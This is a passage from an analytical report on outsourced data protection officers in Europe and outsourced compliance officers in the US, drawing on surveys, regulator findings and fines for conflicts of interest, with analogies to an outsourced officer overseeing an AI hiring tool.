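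The survey's most alarming figure is that 50% of the DPOs had experienced "conflict with management and information manipulation". The layout of the chart suggests that this too is a subtotal, and that it includes the 41% who made the much milder complaint that management did not lead by example on data protection. Clear manipulation was rare, but some of it was close to forgery: 4% had found that management had altered their advice on a data breach without telling them, and 1% (still about 11 of the 1,120 DPOs) had come back from leave to find that somebody had changed their negative impact assessment to a positive one, under their name.

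DPOs can contact the regulator if their organisation does not respect their independence, but 50% said they would not consider doing so, while 48% said they would. The question was hypothetical and only about considering contact, so the share who would actually contact the regulator is probably lower than 48%. Six percent said their organisation had at some point prohibited them from seeking the regulator's advice or contacting it at all.

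The regulators found a few problems specific to external DPOs. In the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, the Dutch authority describes one client that ended a DPO's service contract early, as the contract allowed, and another that did not renew. Both DPOs felt that their clients had punished them for doing their job. The authority met with top management about the terminated contract and sent written questions about the lapsed one. The report gives no outcome for either case, but the authority evidently did not see expiry as purely commercial.

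Some contracts undermine a DPO's independence. Poland's authority found organisations that had signed data processing agreements with their external DPOs. Such agreements treat the DPO as a processor, who has to follow the client's instructions, but a DPO must not receive any. The EDPB also describes an external DPO who served both a controller and its processor, even though the controller has to monitor the processor. An outsourced AI officer would be in the same position if the recruiting company and the supplier of its hiring tool hired the same firm.

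Internal DPOs also have conflicts of interest. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said their DPO was part of the organisation's highest management. An external DPO normally avoids that problem but may still have to write the impact assessment, which more than half of CEDPO's respondents did in some form.

### Influence

In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 82% of DPOs could freely contact the board or senior management, although only 63% could in Spain. Fewer (68%) could take a dissenting opinion straight to top management and the people making the decision, while 26% had to submit it first to a manager or contact who was neither. That share was 40% in both France and Spain. If the recruiting company's officer had to go through the head of personnel, for example, that manager would see any criticism of her own department before the board did.

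Respondents in both surveys most often said that DPOs give regular reports once or twice a year, and about one in six said the DPO was not expected to report to top management at all. In four countries that share was 30% or more, according to the EDPB.

The surveys show less clearly whether organisations follow the advice. CEDPO's respondents could answer that their organisation followed it always (36%), sometimes (59%), rarely (4%) or never. There was no option between "always" and "sometimes", so the 59% includes organisations that ignore the advice once a year as well as those that ignore it every other week. The EDPB's scale ran from "very well" to "very poorly", and very few respondents chose the bottom. Here too, most of the answers came from organisations rating themselves.

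Both questions also cover only the advice that DPOs gave. An organisation that consults its DPO only on easy matters can truthfully answer that it always follows the advice. The low figures for involvement are therefore a reason to give less weight to the high figures for influence.

Written reasons for rejecting advice would be better evidence, but only about a third of organisations always record them. In CEDPO's survey, 39% of DPOs said their organisation rarely or never recorded them. The *National Reports on the CEF DPO* show that nine of the 14 Czech ministries did not document their reasons, and none did so in every case. A client of an outside officer could do better than most organisations by agreeing to answer each recommendation in writing.

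### The missing comparison between internal and external officers

All these results describe DPOs in general. Neither the EDPB's main report nor the slides by Gaullier and colleagues separates external officers' answers about involvement, pressure or advice from those of internal officers. CEDPO's tables split those answers by country instead.

The totals alone show very little about external DPOs. In CEDPO's survey, 15% of respondents were involved all the time, and 28% were external. The share of external DPOs who were involved all the time could therefore be anywhere from zero, if everyone in that 15% was internal, to about 54% (15 divided by 28), if everyone in it was external. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures don't rule out either.

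CEDPO could probably answer part of this question with its existing data, because it asked the same people about their contracts and their experiences. With about 800 internal and 315 external respondents, a gap of seven percentage points or more between the two groups on a yes/no question would be hard to attribute to chance if the sample were random.

A simple comparison would still be misleading, because external DPOs tend to work for smaller organisations. CEDPO's percentages imply that about three-quarters of its external respondents served organisations with fewer than 500 staff, compared with about a third of its internal ones. Small organisations may treat their DPOs differently from large ones, whether the DPO is internal or external. A fairer test would look only at small organisations, where CEDPO has about 240 external and 270 internal respondents. With samples of that size, a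 gap would have to be about nine points to be statistically significant. The EDPB could not adjust for size, because its common questionnaire did not ask about it.

Sector also matters. In Belgium, 61.3% of public-sector respondents thought the DPO's resources were insufficient, compared with 33.3% of private-sector respondents. CEDPO found external DPOs mainly in the private sector. External DPOs could therefore look better resourced than internal ones even if the type of contract made no difference.

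Spain offers a rough substitute for the comparison because so many of its DPOs are external. In the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, its regulator described the answers about resources as fairly positive and the overall results as very positive. But it also worried that some organisations appoint an external DPO as a formality, to satisfy the law without getting involved. A DPO may well have enough resources if the organisation expects little of them, but the Spanish results can't show whether this explains the positive answers. Spain also differs from other countries in many ways besides its use of external DPOs.

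The French labour ministry and several partners, including CNIL, surveyed DPOs three times between 2019 and 2022. Of the 1,811 respondents in the last round, 47% came from fields other than law and IT, and a third had received no GDPR training since 2016. In May 2023, Bruno Rasle, a former DPO, published interviews with 26 DPOs in serious difficulty, some of them isolated or dismissed. He chose them because they were in trouble, so his study can help explain how such conflicts develop, but not how often they happen or whether they happen more to employees or to contractors.

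CNIL has proposed an annual survey of DPOs across the EU. To be useful on outsourcing, it would have to have external DPOs answer about one client at a time, preferably a client picked at random from their list. An external DPO with 40 clients may have excellent access at 30 of them and almost none at the other ten, and a single answer of "sometimes" would not show this difference.

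## Public bodies that hired law firms and service companies as their officers

The two surveys could not separate external DPOs from internal ones, but regulators in Denmark and Italy have looked more directly at external DPOs serving public bodies.

### Danish municipalities and their law firms

The Danish Data Protection Agency questioned municipalities for the regulators' 2023 survey. In the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, it notes that a relatively large number of organisations had outsourced the post of data protection officer (DPO), for example to law firms, but it gives no count. These firms served several municipalities at once, and sometimes also advised them and handled their legal cases. The agency saw this as a risk to the DPO's independence, but it did not report a case in which a firm had softened its findings.

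Only 4% of the Danish municipalities that responded involved their DPO in every data protection issue, compared with a median of about 23% across the participating countries. Denmark has 98 municipalities, so that is about four at most. Another 16% had no internal rule requiring them to consult the DPO, and 17% reported lacking the resources for the DPO's tasks. The agency still rated awareness and compliance among municipalities as quite high because most answers were positive. It did not split the figures by type of DPO, so municipalities with a DPO on staff may involve that person just as rarely as those with an external one.

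The agency worried about law firms because a DPO might have to judge advice from their own firm. Suppose a municipality asks its law firm whether it may combine school and social services records to find children who need help, and the firm says yes. A year later a parent complains, and the municipality's DPO, who works at the same firm, has to investigate. If the DPO finds the project unlawful, the firm's advice was wrong, and the municipality might want its money back. Like litigation, the firm's earlier advice could impair the DPO's judgement, so it falls under the broader part of the X-FAB test.

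A law firm can also earn much more from advising a municipality and handling its litigation than from serving as its DPO. A critical report that annoys the municipality then puts all of that income at risk.

*Documento di indirizzo su designazione, posizione e compiti del Responsabile* (2021), guidance for public bodies from Italy's data protection regulator, Garante Privacy, describes a municipality whose data protection officer (DPO) was also its defence lawyer in a citizen's lawsuit. The municipality saw no conflict because the lawsuit wasn't about data protection. The regulator disagreed, because it is hard to know in advance that a case will never involve personal data, and because citizens who need the DPO will doubt the independence of someone who defends the municipality in court. It recommends, but does not require, that all public bodies choose a DPO who does not represent them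 in court at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor has a rule for EU institutions, but it covers only data protection cases.

In 2019 the Danish agency had checked the resources, tasks and qualifications of the DPOs of a couple of municipalities and found no breach. After the 2023 survey it opened an investigation into the outsourcing of DPOs, to find out whether municipalities had organised themselves so that their DPOs could do the job and remain independent. It expected the work to continue through the spring of 2024, but does not appear to have published the outcome. The Danish case therefore shows that law firms sometimes held both roles, but not how often they did or how much harm it caused.

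At least one Danish law firm carries out checks as DPO as well as answering questions. Bird & Bird is the appointed DPO of Danmarks Miljøportal, a public portal for environmental data. Its *DPO-rapport* (2025), written for the portal's management, has a section of about five pages on these checks. The firm describes its reporting as annual, but the report covers 2023–2024 and follows one for 2021/2022, so management may get a formal report only every other year.

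### Italian companies with hundreds of clients

In 2019 and 2020 Garante Privacy inspected companies that sell DPO services to public bodies, to find out how many DPO posts each company held and whether it also supplied the client's IT. Some companies were DPO for hundreds of public bodies, often across the whole country. They tended to name the same few people as the contact for every client and to support them with a very small team. In some cases the team also had other work, such as administration or workplace safety training.

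Low prices help to explain this. Some public bodies had offered only a few hundred euros for the service and awarded the contract to the lowest bidder. At €500 a year per client, a DPO working alone would need 100 clients to bring in €50,000, and could give each about two days a year. Belgium's regulator found 15 days too few for one municipality. Even a conscientious DPO can't do the job properly at that price, so a public body that sets such a fee is at least as much to blame as the company that accepts it.

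Garante Privacy sets no maximum number of clients for an external officer. It suggests that public bodies ask bidders how many clients they already have and what kind, and that they judge bids on quality as well as price. It also warns against considering only law graduates or members of the bar, because a lawyer may never have worked on data protection.

In some cases it was unclear who the DPO was. A company won the contract and the mayor then appointed a person named in its bid, but the documents did not make the company's own role clear. Some public bodies also signed data processing agreements with the company, the same mistake that Poland's authority found. Garante Privacy wants every document to name the same DPO, and it wants the DPO's helpers to take instructions for that work from the DPO alone. It also suggests a clause requiring the company to report any change of the named person.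 This protects the client against a less qualified replacement, but it does not protect a DPO whom the company removes because the client complained.

Some contracts lasted only as long as the mayor's term. The regulator objected that this could make the DPO dependent on the politician whose administration they have to monitor. It recommends contracts of about three years, which give a DPO time to get to know the organisation and put safeguards in place.

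Italian public bodies must also follow a rotation principle when they award smaller contracts, which discourages them from repeatedly hiring the same supplier. A DPO who doesn't expect a second contract has less reason to please the client. But the client loses its DPO just when that person knows the organisation well. If the next contract isn't ready in time, the public body has to appoint a qualified member of staff until it is.

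The inspectors also found that some companies had too little contact with their clients. Some public bodies complained that their DPO had neglected agreed tasks, such as training staff or helping to map how the organisation used personal data. Bringing the post in-house would fix only part of this, because public bodies also left internal DPOs out, especially when answering the regulator's enquiries. Garante Privacy blames both DPOs, who often propose too little, and public bodies, which tend to treat the appointment as a formality.

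Most of the remedies it suggests are cheap, and a company with an outsourced AI officer could copy them:

- a suitably senior member of staff whom the officer can always reach
- a shared calendar with regular meetings
- minutes of visits and a record of remote work
- an email address that belongs to the officer, so that messages don't pass through the client's own offices
- a list of the officer's activities in the contract

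The Italian findings are good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because the inspectors went looking for companies with too many clients or conflicting roles, and the guidance doesn't give the number of companies they visited. The regulator also addressed at least eleven decisions about DPOs to public bodies between February 2021 and December 2022, but the *National Reports on the CEF DPO* list them without distinguishing internal from external DPOs.

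### Officers who also work for the supplier

Many Italian public bodies had chosen their IT supplier as DPO, which was convenient because they already had a contract with it. In some of the country's poorer areas, a company owned by a consortium of public bodies offered to be the DPO for the consortium's members at no charge beyond the annual fee they already paid for its other services. Sometimes the same employees provided technical support and did the DPO's work.

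As a processor, the IT supplier takes instructions from the client, which a DPO may not do. The DPO also has to assess whether the supplier is reliable and its security adequate. A DPO employed by the supplier would be assessing their own employer, and often its software too. After a data breach, the DPO should help the client work out what went wrong, and the supplier may have been at fault.

Garante Privacy found that some of these public bodies had never signed a processing contract with their supplier, which the GDPR requires. It argues that an independent DPO would have pointed this out. An independent but incompetent DPO might also have missed it, but this is the most concrete sign in the Italian material that a conflict of interest did damage. The recruiting company would run the same risk if the supplier of its hiring tool included an AI officer in the price.

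The regulator advises public bodies not to appoint a supplier as DPO. It allows an exception if a public body has specific reasons why it can't avoid doing so. In that case, the DPO must not be a senior manager of the supplier or of the department that provides the service, and the supplier must keep its DPO work strictly separate from that service. The public body must document all this and explain its choice. Even then, the regulator accepts that some risk of a conflict of interest remains. A small municipality would also struggle to check whether its supplier keeps the two teams apart.

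Garante Privacy considers additional work on workplace safety generally compatible with being a DPO, although it takes up time. But Germany's contribution to the *National Reports on the CEF DPO* expects conflicts of interest to arise regularly when DPOs also receive reports from whistleblowers, a combination that an EU directive suggests for smaller organisations.

A conflict is harder to spot when the DPO is independent of the supplier but has both the supplier and its customer as clients. The European Data Protection Board described one such DPO in its 2024 report. Each appointment looks harmless on its own, since the DPO sells no IT and makes no decisions about the data. The conflict arises because one client buys from the other, for example when a municipality wants to buy a school records system from a supplier that has the same DPO.

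The GDPR allows the municipality to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. The municipality asks its DPO whether this supplier does. If the DPO says no, the supplier, which is also the DPO's client, would lose the sale. If the purchase goes ahead, the same person advises both sides as they negotiate a processing contract, in which the municipality wants broad rights to inspect the supplier and the supplier wants narrow ones.

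Once the system is running, the DPO learns from the supplier's engineers that the backups are not encrypted. The municipality needs to know, but the DPO has a duty of secrecy to the supplier. Telling the municipality might breach that duty, but if the DPO says nothing, the municipality won't know about a risk to its pupils.

If hackers steal backups that a supplier holds for a municipality, the supplier must inform the municipality without undue delay, which starts the municipality's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator. A data protection officer (DPO) who serves both first advises the supplier on what to tell the municipality and when, then advises the municipality on whether the supplier told it enough and soon enough. If the two dispute who should pay, good advice to one will harm the other.

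Even an honest DPO could face all of these problems. A firm can reduce them by assigning a different person to each client and keeping the clients' files separate, but it would still earn money from both clients. A simpler precaution is for the client to ask before signing whether the firm works for any of its suppliers, and to ask again whenever the client takes on a new supplier.

### A shared specialist or a part-time clerk

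Small public bodies have a reasonable reply to these criticisms. A village with 2,000 inhabitants must have a DPO, and if it doesn't hire one from outside, it will probably give the job to a busy clerk. A specialist who serves 20 similar villages will have seen the same software and the same mistakes many times. Garante Privacy accepts that small municipalities and schools share DPOs to save money and simplify recruitment. It asks for more care if the clients handle sensitive data, as health authorities do, or if they differ a lot from each other, since the DPO then has more to learn.

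Some of the *National Reports on the CEF DPO* support the claim that the alternative to an external DPO is often poor. In Italy's public sector, some DPOs spent less than 5% of their time on the role, and almost none had a deputy to cover for illness or holidays. In Belgium, 10% of respondents said the DPO was not required to have any particular expertise in data protection, and 19% said the DPO had less than two years' experience in it. In Liechtenstein, a third of the DPOs who replied could spend at most eight hours a year on training. These figures don't separate internal from external DPOs, so some of the inexperienced ones may be contractors.

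An internal DPO in a small organisation is also more likely to have a conflict of interest, because the few people senior enough for the job tend to make the decisions. Italian public bodies had appointed officials such as a vice-president, an administrative director and a head of general affairs. Garante Privacy considers it unacceptable to combine such posts with the DPO role in large administrations, but it lets small ones weigh the risk case by case. A small body that rejects an outside firm because of possible conflicts could therefore appoint an insider with a more serious conflict.

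A public body can also provide a shared specialist. Københavns Kommune (the City of Copenhagen) reported that in 2024 its own data protection officer (DPO) office also served 146 self-governing institutions that have operating agreements with the city. The office has many clients but doesn't have to compete for them on price. It could face a conflict of interest if one of the institutions disagreed with the city about who may see certain data, because both sides have the same DPO.

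No regulator seems to have compared similar small municipalities, some with a shared specialist and some with a part-time clerk, so the reply is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing when the specialist has enough time. A DPO who gives each client two days a year may know the law much better than the clerk, but will rarely hear about a new system before it is in use. If 20 municipalities instead paid €4,000 a year each, they could hire one full-time specialist for €80,000, who would have 11 days a year for each municipality. Garante Privacy suggests that bodies sharing a DPO agree in advance on how to divide the DPO's time, which would stop the largest municipality from taking most of it.

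## Fines for conflicts of interest and whether an outsider avoids them

Regulators in at least seven European countries have fined organisations because their data protection officer (DPO) had a conflict of interest. Twelve such fines, the latest from August 2026, all concerned insiders, usually a director or a head of department. Firms that supply external DPOs cite such fines as a reason to hire one. An outsider would have avoided those conflicts, but outsiders have others, which are harder for a regulator to find.

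### Two Belgian heads of department

In April 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer (DPO) was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. The company, a telecom services provider according to Bird & Bird's *In-house DPOs*, argued that the director role was purely advisory and involved no decisions about why or how to process personal data. The law firm CMS reports that the authority disagreed, because anyone responsible for those three departments necessarily decides what they do with personal data. For example, a director who decided to search employees' emails for an internal audit would then have to judge, as DPO, whether the search was lawful.

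The authority accepted that the conflict was not deliberate but found the company seriously negligent. When CMS wrote about the decision, the company could still appeal. CMS says the fine surprised many people, because DPOs often work in compliance departments. It also says the fine may leave companies with a dilemma, because a DPO needs enough seniority to do the job, but somebody that senior often controls some processing of personal data.

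In December 2021 the same authority fined a bank €75,000. The bank's DPO also headed a department that included risk management. According to Fondia, a legal services company, the authority thought that anyone running the department would necessarily determine the purposes and means of its data processing.

Both findings of a conflict rest largely on the person's position. The later X-FAB Dresden judgment calls for a closer look at how the organisation works, so a regulator today would be wise to identify decisions the DPO made. Even on that approach, the bank might well have lost, since a head of risk management usually helps decide which customers to check and what data to use.

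### A Berlin manager who monitored his own companies

In September 2022, Berlin's regulator imposed the largest of the twelve fines, €525,000, on a subsidiary of an e-commerce group. According to the Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022), the DPO was also the managing director of two other companies in the group, which processed personal data for the subsidiary when they provided customer service and carried out orders. As DPO, he had to check whether the two companies he ran obeyed data protection law.

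If a customer complains that the call centre gave her address to a stranger, the DPO has to find out whether the call centre trains its staff properly and judge whether the subsidiary should demand changes or, in a bad case, switch to another call centre. But the DPO is also the call centre's managing director, so he is responsible for the training, would have to pay for the changes and would lose the subsidiary's business if it switched.

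The regulator issued a warning in 2021, but he was still the DPO when it inspected again in 2022. The regulator treated this delay of almost a year as intentional, which counted against the company. It also considered the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros and the large number of employees and customers who relied on the DPO as a contact. The company got some credit for cooperating and for ending the conflict during the proceedings. The fine was not yet legally binding when the regulator announced it.

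The GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Berlin fine was at most about 5% of the maximum. The company could probably have avoided it by replacing its DPO after the warning, which makes the case poor evidence that an ordinary conflict of interest costs half a million euros.

The Berlin case is still the most relevant of these to outsourcing, because a supplier that sells both a service and the oversight of it is in much the same position. The regulator objected that a DPO can't both make decisions about data protection and monitor them. That objection would apply just as well if the call centre were an independent firm whose managing director also served as its client's DPO. The financial pressure would probably be worse, because an independent supplier loses money when a client takes work away, whereas the money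 may stay in the group when one subsidiary takes work away from another.

The comparison is weaker if the supplier chooses a junior lawyer as DPO instead of its manager. She makes no decisions about how the call centre handles data, so she wouldn't be monitoring her own decisions. But she would have to report her boss's failures to his customer. Berlin's reasoning doesn't quite cover her, although the Italian regulator's advice against appointing IT suppliers does.

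### Directors as data protection officers

An Austrian diagnostic laboratory, which had about 200 employees during the Covid-19 pandemic, made its managing director its data protection officer (DPO) in 2021. He was also a shareholder, according to Rouse's *A Costly Conflict of Interest* (2025). The company argued that he was fully aware of his two roles and that combining them was more efficient during the pandemic, but Austria's regulator fined it €5,000. The company had given him no set hours for the DPO role, no separate budget and no direct reporting line to the supervisory board, according to Zunic Law's *CEO as Data Protection Officer?*.

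In December 2024, Italy's regulator went further and declared a DPO's appointment void. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, a credit rehabilitation company had its own legal representative as DPO, and the regulator fined it €70,000 for several breaches, including keeping data too long and having no contracts with its processors. If other regulators follow this reasoning, a company with a badly conflicted DPO may be treated as having had no DPO, which is a second breach if the company must have one. A client could face the same risk with an external DPO, for instance if the DPO also manages the client's IT supplier.

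At least two of the fines date from 2026, both in Poland. In January Poland's regulator, UODO, fined Polish Post because its DPO also held a managerial post directly connected with processing personal data. The amount is listed in the consultancy ODO 24's *Summary of GDPR financial penalties*. In UODO's *Podsumowanie miesiąca* (2026), the regulator's president explains that before giving a DPO other duties, an organisation must analyse the risk in writing and set rules that prevent conflicts and leave enough time for the DPO's work. In August a bailiff was fined €3,578 for being his own DPO (Holzhofer, *3.578 Euro Bußgeld gegen Gerichtsvollzieher*, 2026).

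The remaining cases come from a round-up on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, and from EDPB's *Polish SA*, a notice about the company Specer.

| Organisation | The DPO's other role | Fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specer, Poland | Chairman | €2,700 | EDPB |
| Bailiff, Poland | The bailiff himself | €3,578 | Holzhofer |
| Diagnostic laboratory, Austria | Managing director and shareholder | €5,000 | Rouse |
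| Asper Biogene, Estonia | Member of the management board | €5,000 of a total of €85,000, after a data breach | Mondaq |
| Public body, Italy | Several key positions, which also left too little time | €6,000 | Mondaq |
| Company, Croatia | Procurator (a key decision-maker) | €12,000 | Mondaq |
| Business information publisher, Croatia | Director | €40,000, partly for misclassifying personal data | Mondaq |
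| Polish Post | Managerial post connected with data processing | PLN 978,128 (about €230,000) | ODO 24 |

The larger Croatian fine and the Italian company's €70,000 fine also covered breaches unrelated to the DPO. The median of the other ten fines, counting only the €5,000 part of the Estonian one, is €9,000. If a full-time specialist costs €80,000 a year, €9,000 pays for about 25 working days. A company that cared only about money might keep a DPO with a conflict of interest until a regulator complained, so the fines alone are a weak reason to outsource.

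### Telenor and its external officer

Norway's regulator fined the telecom company Telenor ASA NOK 4 million (roughly €340,000) in March 2025. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2573* shows that the regulator relied on the rules about resources, independence and reporting, not Article 38(6), which prohibits conflicts of interest. The fine therefore isn't quite a conflict-of-interest case, though lawyers often cite it as one.

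Telenor's DPO spent half his time in that role and half as an associate lawyer in the legal department. Eva Jarbekk, a partner at a Norwegian law firm, explains that the regulator questioned whether the two jobs were compatible but didn't decide. An associate depends on a supervising lawyer and may avoid trouble to get a full licence. The regulator also left open whether a DPO may own shares in the company. It mainly criticised Telenor for never assessing these risks. Telenor's job description separated the two roles with a blank line in a spreadsheet, which the regulator considered insufficient.

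The regulator's other criticisms would apply to an outsider too. Telenor had no established routine for the DPO to report to top management, and the DPO's line manager decided on data protection spending case by case. The regulator also thought a half-time post was too little for a company of about 1,500 people. A half-time post is around 110 working days a year, so if a company like Telenor replaced its half-time lawyer with an external DPO for two days a month, it would end the conflict but cut the DPO's time by more than three-quarters.

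Telenor had used an external DPO for a while. The DPO reported being unable to do the job effectively and independently because of unclear reporting lines, problems with access to top management and "interference in reporting". When a colleague complained in April 2021 of a large backlog of impact assessments, the DPO answered that the backlog was a symptom of wider problems, including unclear responsibilities and the lack of an inventory. Being an outsider evidently didn't give this DPO access or influence. It may have made it easier for the DPO to be blunt, and the regulator later quoted the DPO's report in its decision. An employee might have written the same thing, though many DPOs fear management's reaction.

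*Norway's Privacy Regulator Issues Fine for Organizational GDPR Breaches* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) reports that the case began with anonymous tips. Telenor discontinued its DPO arrangement after receiving notice from the regulator, according to MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025). Telenor had always considered the post voluntary, but the regulator held that the GDPR's rules apply to a voluntary DPO as well. Jarbekk advises companies that don't need a DPO but want someone to work on data protection to choose another title if they want to avoid those rules.

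*Årsrapport for 2025*, the annual report of the Norwegian regulator Datatilsynet, lists the decision as a fine, an order and a reprimand. Telenor could appeal only to a district court, and Jarbekk was unsure whether it would do so over such a small amount.

A Polish case also concerned the DPO's place in the hierarchy. Toyota Bank Polska had put its DPO under the director of IT security. Mondaq gives the fine as €132,000, which also covered a failure to document profiling. A company can make the same mistake with an external DPO by letting the head of IT manage the contract.

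### The conflicts an outsider escapes

Proliance's *Conflicts of interest among data protection officers can lead to fines* (2022) uses the Berlin case to advertise the company's external DPOs. At one point it mistakenly says that the regulator fined the DPO rather than the company. After the Italian decision, Datenschutz notizen called outsourcing "often the most legally sound, operationally effective, and regulator-aligned solution". CMS more cautiously suggests considering an external DPO if an organisation can't find a suitable insider.

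The sellers have a good argument about these fines. A DPO from an unrelated firm isn't the client's chairman, managing director or head of risk, and so doesn't have to judge their own decisions in one of those jobs. Proliance also points out that small companies often have nobody below management with the necessary expertise. The Polish bailiff is an extreme example. If none of his staff knows data protection law, he can train one of them or hire an outsider, but he can't serve as DPO himself.

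Larger organisations can also appoint an employee who makes no decisions about personal data, and Polish Post could presumably have found one among its staff. Such an employee may have less standing with managers and, like Telenor's associate lawyer, may depend on one of them for promotion. The alternative is an outsider, who worries about contract renewal. The fines provide no evidence about which of the two gives more honest advice.

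### The conflicts an outsider acquires

An external DPO's firm may also sell fixes for the problems the DPO finds. Say the recruiting company pays €6,000 a year for a DPO, who reports that the impact assessment for the hiring tool is inadequate. The DPO's colleagues offer to write a new one for €15,000. The company can't easily tell whether the old assessment was inadequate, since it hired the DPO because it lacked that expertise. If it accepts, the DPO will have to check a colleague's work, and might be too lenient instead of too strict. An employee on a fixed salary has no such financial reason to find extra work.

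The company could reduce this problem by forbidding the DPO's firm to sell it anything else. The company would then have to pay another firm to get to know the hiring tool, which might cost more. Under a milder rule, the company would get a second quote for any work the DPO recommends and, if the DPO's firm gets the job, have someone outside that firm review the work.

Two other conflicts depend on the size of the external DPO's firm. A larger firm has less reason to fear losing any one client, but it is more likely to serve both a company and its supplier. A reader of the blog datenschutz notizen raised the first conflict in objecting to the blog's argument, writing that a company that dislikes its external DPO's advice can fire the DPO and hire another. The law forbids firing a DPO for their advice, but the client can usually let the contract expire. Partene (2025), in *DPOs Can Wear Many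 Hats, But Not All*, warns that DPOs shared among several organisations risk the second conflict.

A self-employed data protection officer (DPO) with ten equally large clients loses a tenth of their income when one leaves. Ten clients make only 45 pairs, so the chance that one client supplies another is small. Proliance has more than 2,500 clients, and losing an average one would cost it 0.04% of its revenue. But 2,500 clients make about 3.1 million pairs. If Proliance were DPO to all its clients, and one pair in 10,000 consisted of a company and a supplier that handles its data, it would be DPO to both companies in about 310 pairs. A large firm can assign a different person to each company, which a self-employed DPO can't do. But the firm's low dependence on any one client may make little difference to its consultants if their bonuses depend on keeping clients.

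Article 38(6) doesn't clearly cover a fear of losing the client, but the EDPB notice on Specer defines a conflict of interest more broadly, as a situation that might adversely affect someone's "impartial and disinterested performance" of their duties. Read literally, that includes the fear of losing a client. Selling remedial work and serving a supplier fit even the article's narrower wording fairly well.

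### Why the fines all concern insiders

None of the twelve conflict fines concerned a DPO from an unrelated outside firm, and neither Mondaq's round-up nor Partene's article mentions such a fine. One may still exist, since regulators publish their decisions in many languages and often leave out names. The nearest case is the 2023 Belgian ruling on a municipality that gave its external DPO only 120 hours a year, but it concerned those limited hours, not a conflict of interest.

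Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. About 30% of DPOs are external, according to the two large surveys. If fines fell on organisations with internal and external DPOs in proportion to their numbers, the probability that all twelve fines would involve internal DPOs would be 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. These twelve aren't a random sample, because lawyers tend to write about cases that will worry their clients, who are mostly companies with their own staff as DPOs. But external DPOs probably have fewer conflicts of the kind that regulators punish.

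Regulators also find it much easier to prove an internal DPO's conflict of interest. Organisations must give the regulator their DPO's contact details, and a company register shows who the directors are, so comparing the two takes a few minutes. The Austrian laboratory had not told the regulator about its DPO, so this check was impossible there. A regulator who suspects an external DPO has to find out what else the DPO's firm sells, to whom and for how much. The client's employees may not know this either, so they are less likely to send an anonymous tip like those about Telenor.

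Even obvious conflicts rarely lead to a fine. Partene cites the regulators' 2023 survey, in which 17% of respondents said the DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data. If the true share were only a tenth of that, about 12,000 of the more than 700,000 organisations with registered DPOs would have this problem. Only a dozen fines are known, which suggests that nearly all of these conflicts go unpunished. A less visible conflict could therefore easily be fairly common without regulators having fined anyone for it.

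Italy's regulator found such conflicts when it looked for them. A client can check for some of them itself. The GDPR requires organisations to publish their DPO's contact details, which usually appear in a privacy notice, so the recruiting company can check whether its hiring tool's supplier uses the same DPO firm. The notice won't show consulting or legal work that the firm does for the supplier. To find out about that, the company would have to give the firm a list of its suppliers and ask which are clients.

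## Outsourced chief compliance officers at US investment advisers

US investment advisers, who manage or advise on clients' money for a fee, have been able to outsource a similar post, that of chief compliance officer (CCO), since 2004. Larger advisers generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. SEC rules require each registered adviser to adopt written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and name a CCO to administer them. In 2015 SEC staff examined a group of firms with outside CCOs and described what separated the arrangements that worked from those that didn't.

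A CCO has more power than a DPO but less independence. In the document that introduced the rule, quoted in Venable's *SEC Focus on CCO Outsourcing* (2016), the SEC says it expects the CCO to have enough seniority and authority "to compel others to adhere to the compliance policies and procedures". A DPO can only advise. But the rule for advisers doesn't forbid management from instructing the CCO, and many CCOs write the policies they later review, which would look like a conflict of interest in a DPO. The American record is therefore more useful as evidence about access and influence than about independence.

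### How many advisers outsource the post

Outside companies paid nearly 8% of the chief compliance officers at SEC-registered advisers in 2024, according to Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?*, and the share had risen for three years in a row. ThinkAdvisor's *Number of RIAs Sets New Record* (2026) counts 16,544 of these advisers in 2025, 674 more than in 2024, so nearly 8% of the 2024 total is roughly 1,200 firms, which tend to be smaller. Outsourcing some compliance work is much more common than outsourcing the post. About 38% of registered advisers outsourced at least some of their compliance work in 2014, according to an estimate in Foley & Lardner's *A Source of Concern for the SEC*.

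Financial Planning also reports that more than 2,500 CCOs across the industry serve two or more advisers. They can't all be outsourced CCOs at SEC-registered firms, which have only about 1,200 such posts. The count probably includes employees who cover several sister companies and officers at small advisers that register with a state instead. More than 60 CCOs serve at least five advisers, and just over a dozen serve ten or more.

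### What the examiners found in 2015

SEC staff carried out nearly 20 examinations of advisers and funds whose CCO came from an unaffiliated company. They published the results on 9 November 2015 in a risk alert, a notice to the industry about weaknesses examiners have seen. According to O'Brien, Hurwitz and colleagues in *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers*, the examiners interviewed both the CCOs and senior employees. They wanted to know whether the CCO had enough authority and resources, whether the policies were likely to prevent and detect violations, and whether the firm acted before problems arose or only afterwards.

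In several cases, SEC staff judged the outside officer "generally effective". Mondaq's *SEC Concern Over Outsourcing Compliance Functions* (2015) reports that these officers generally had regular, often in-person contact with the firm, good relationships, enough support and access to documents, and knowledge of both the business and the rules.

Personal contact made the clearest difference. When the officer often dealt with employees in person, the examiners found fewer mismatches between the firm's written policies and what its staff did. These officers could also usually get the changes they thought necessary, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Outsourcing Compliance Officer Role Can Be Rife With Risk* (2015). Officers who worked by email or from a preset checklist understood the business less well. In some firms, the managers and the officer gave the examiners different accounts of the firm's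 main risks. The recruiting company could run a similar, simple test by separately asking its hiring manager and its outsourced AI officer what happens to an applicant the tool scores amber.

The examiners also found that some firms could "selectively provide records" to their officer for the annual review, which may have made the reviews less accurate. Officers who could get whatever records they wanted wrote reviews that more closely matched the firm's actual practice.

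The check of 300 rejected applications at the recruiting company would fail for the same reason unless the officer drew them at random. If the personnel department picks the 300, it can leave out every bad rejection, perhaps unintentionally, by sending the files with the fullest notes, and the officer would learn very little about the rest.

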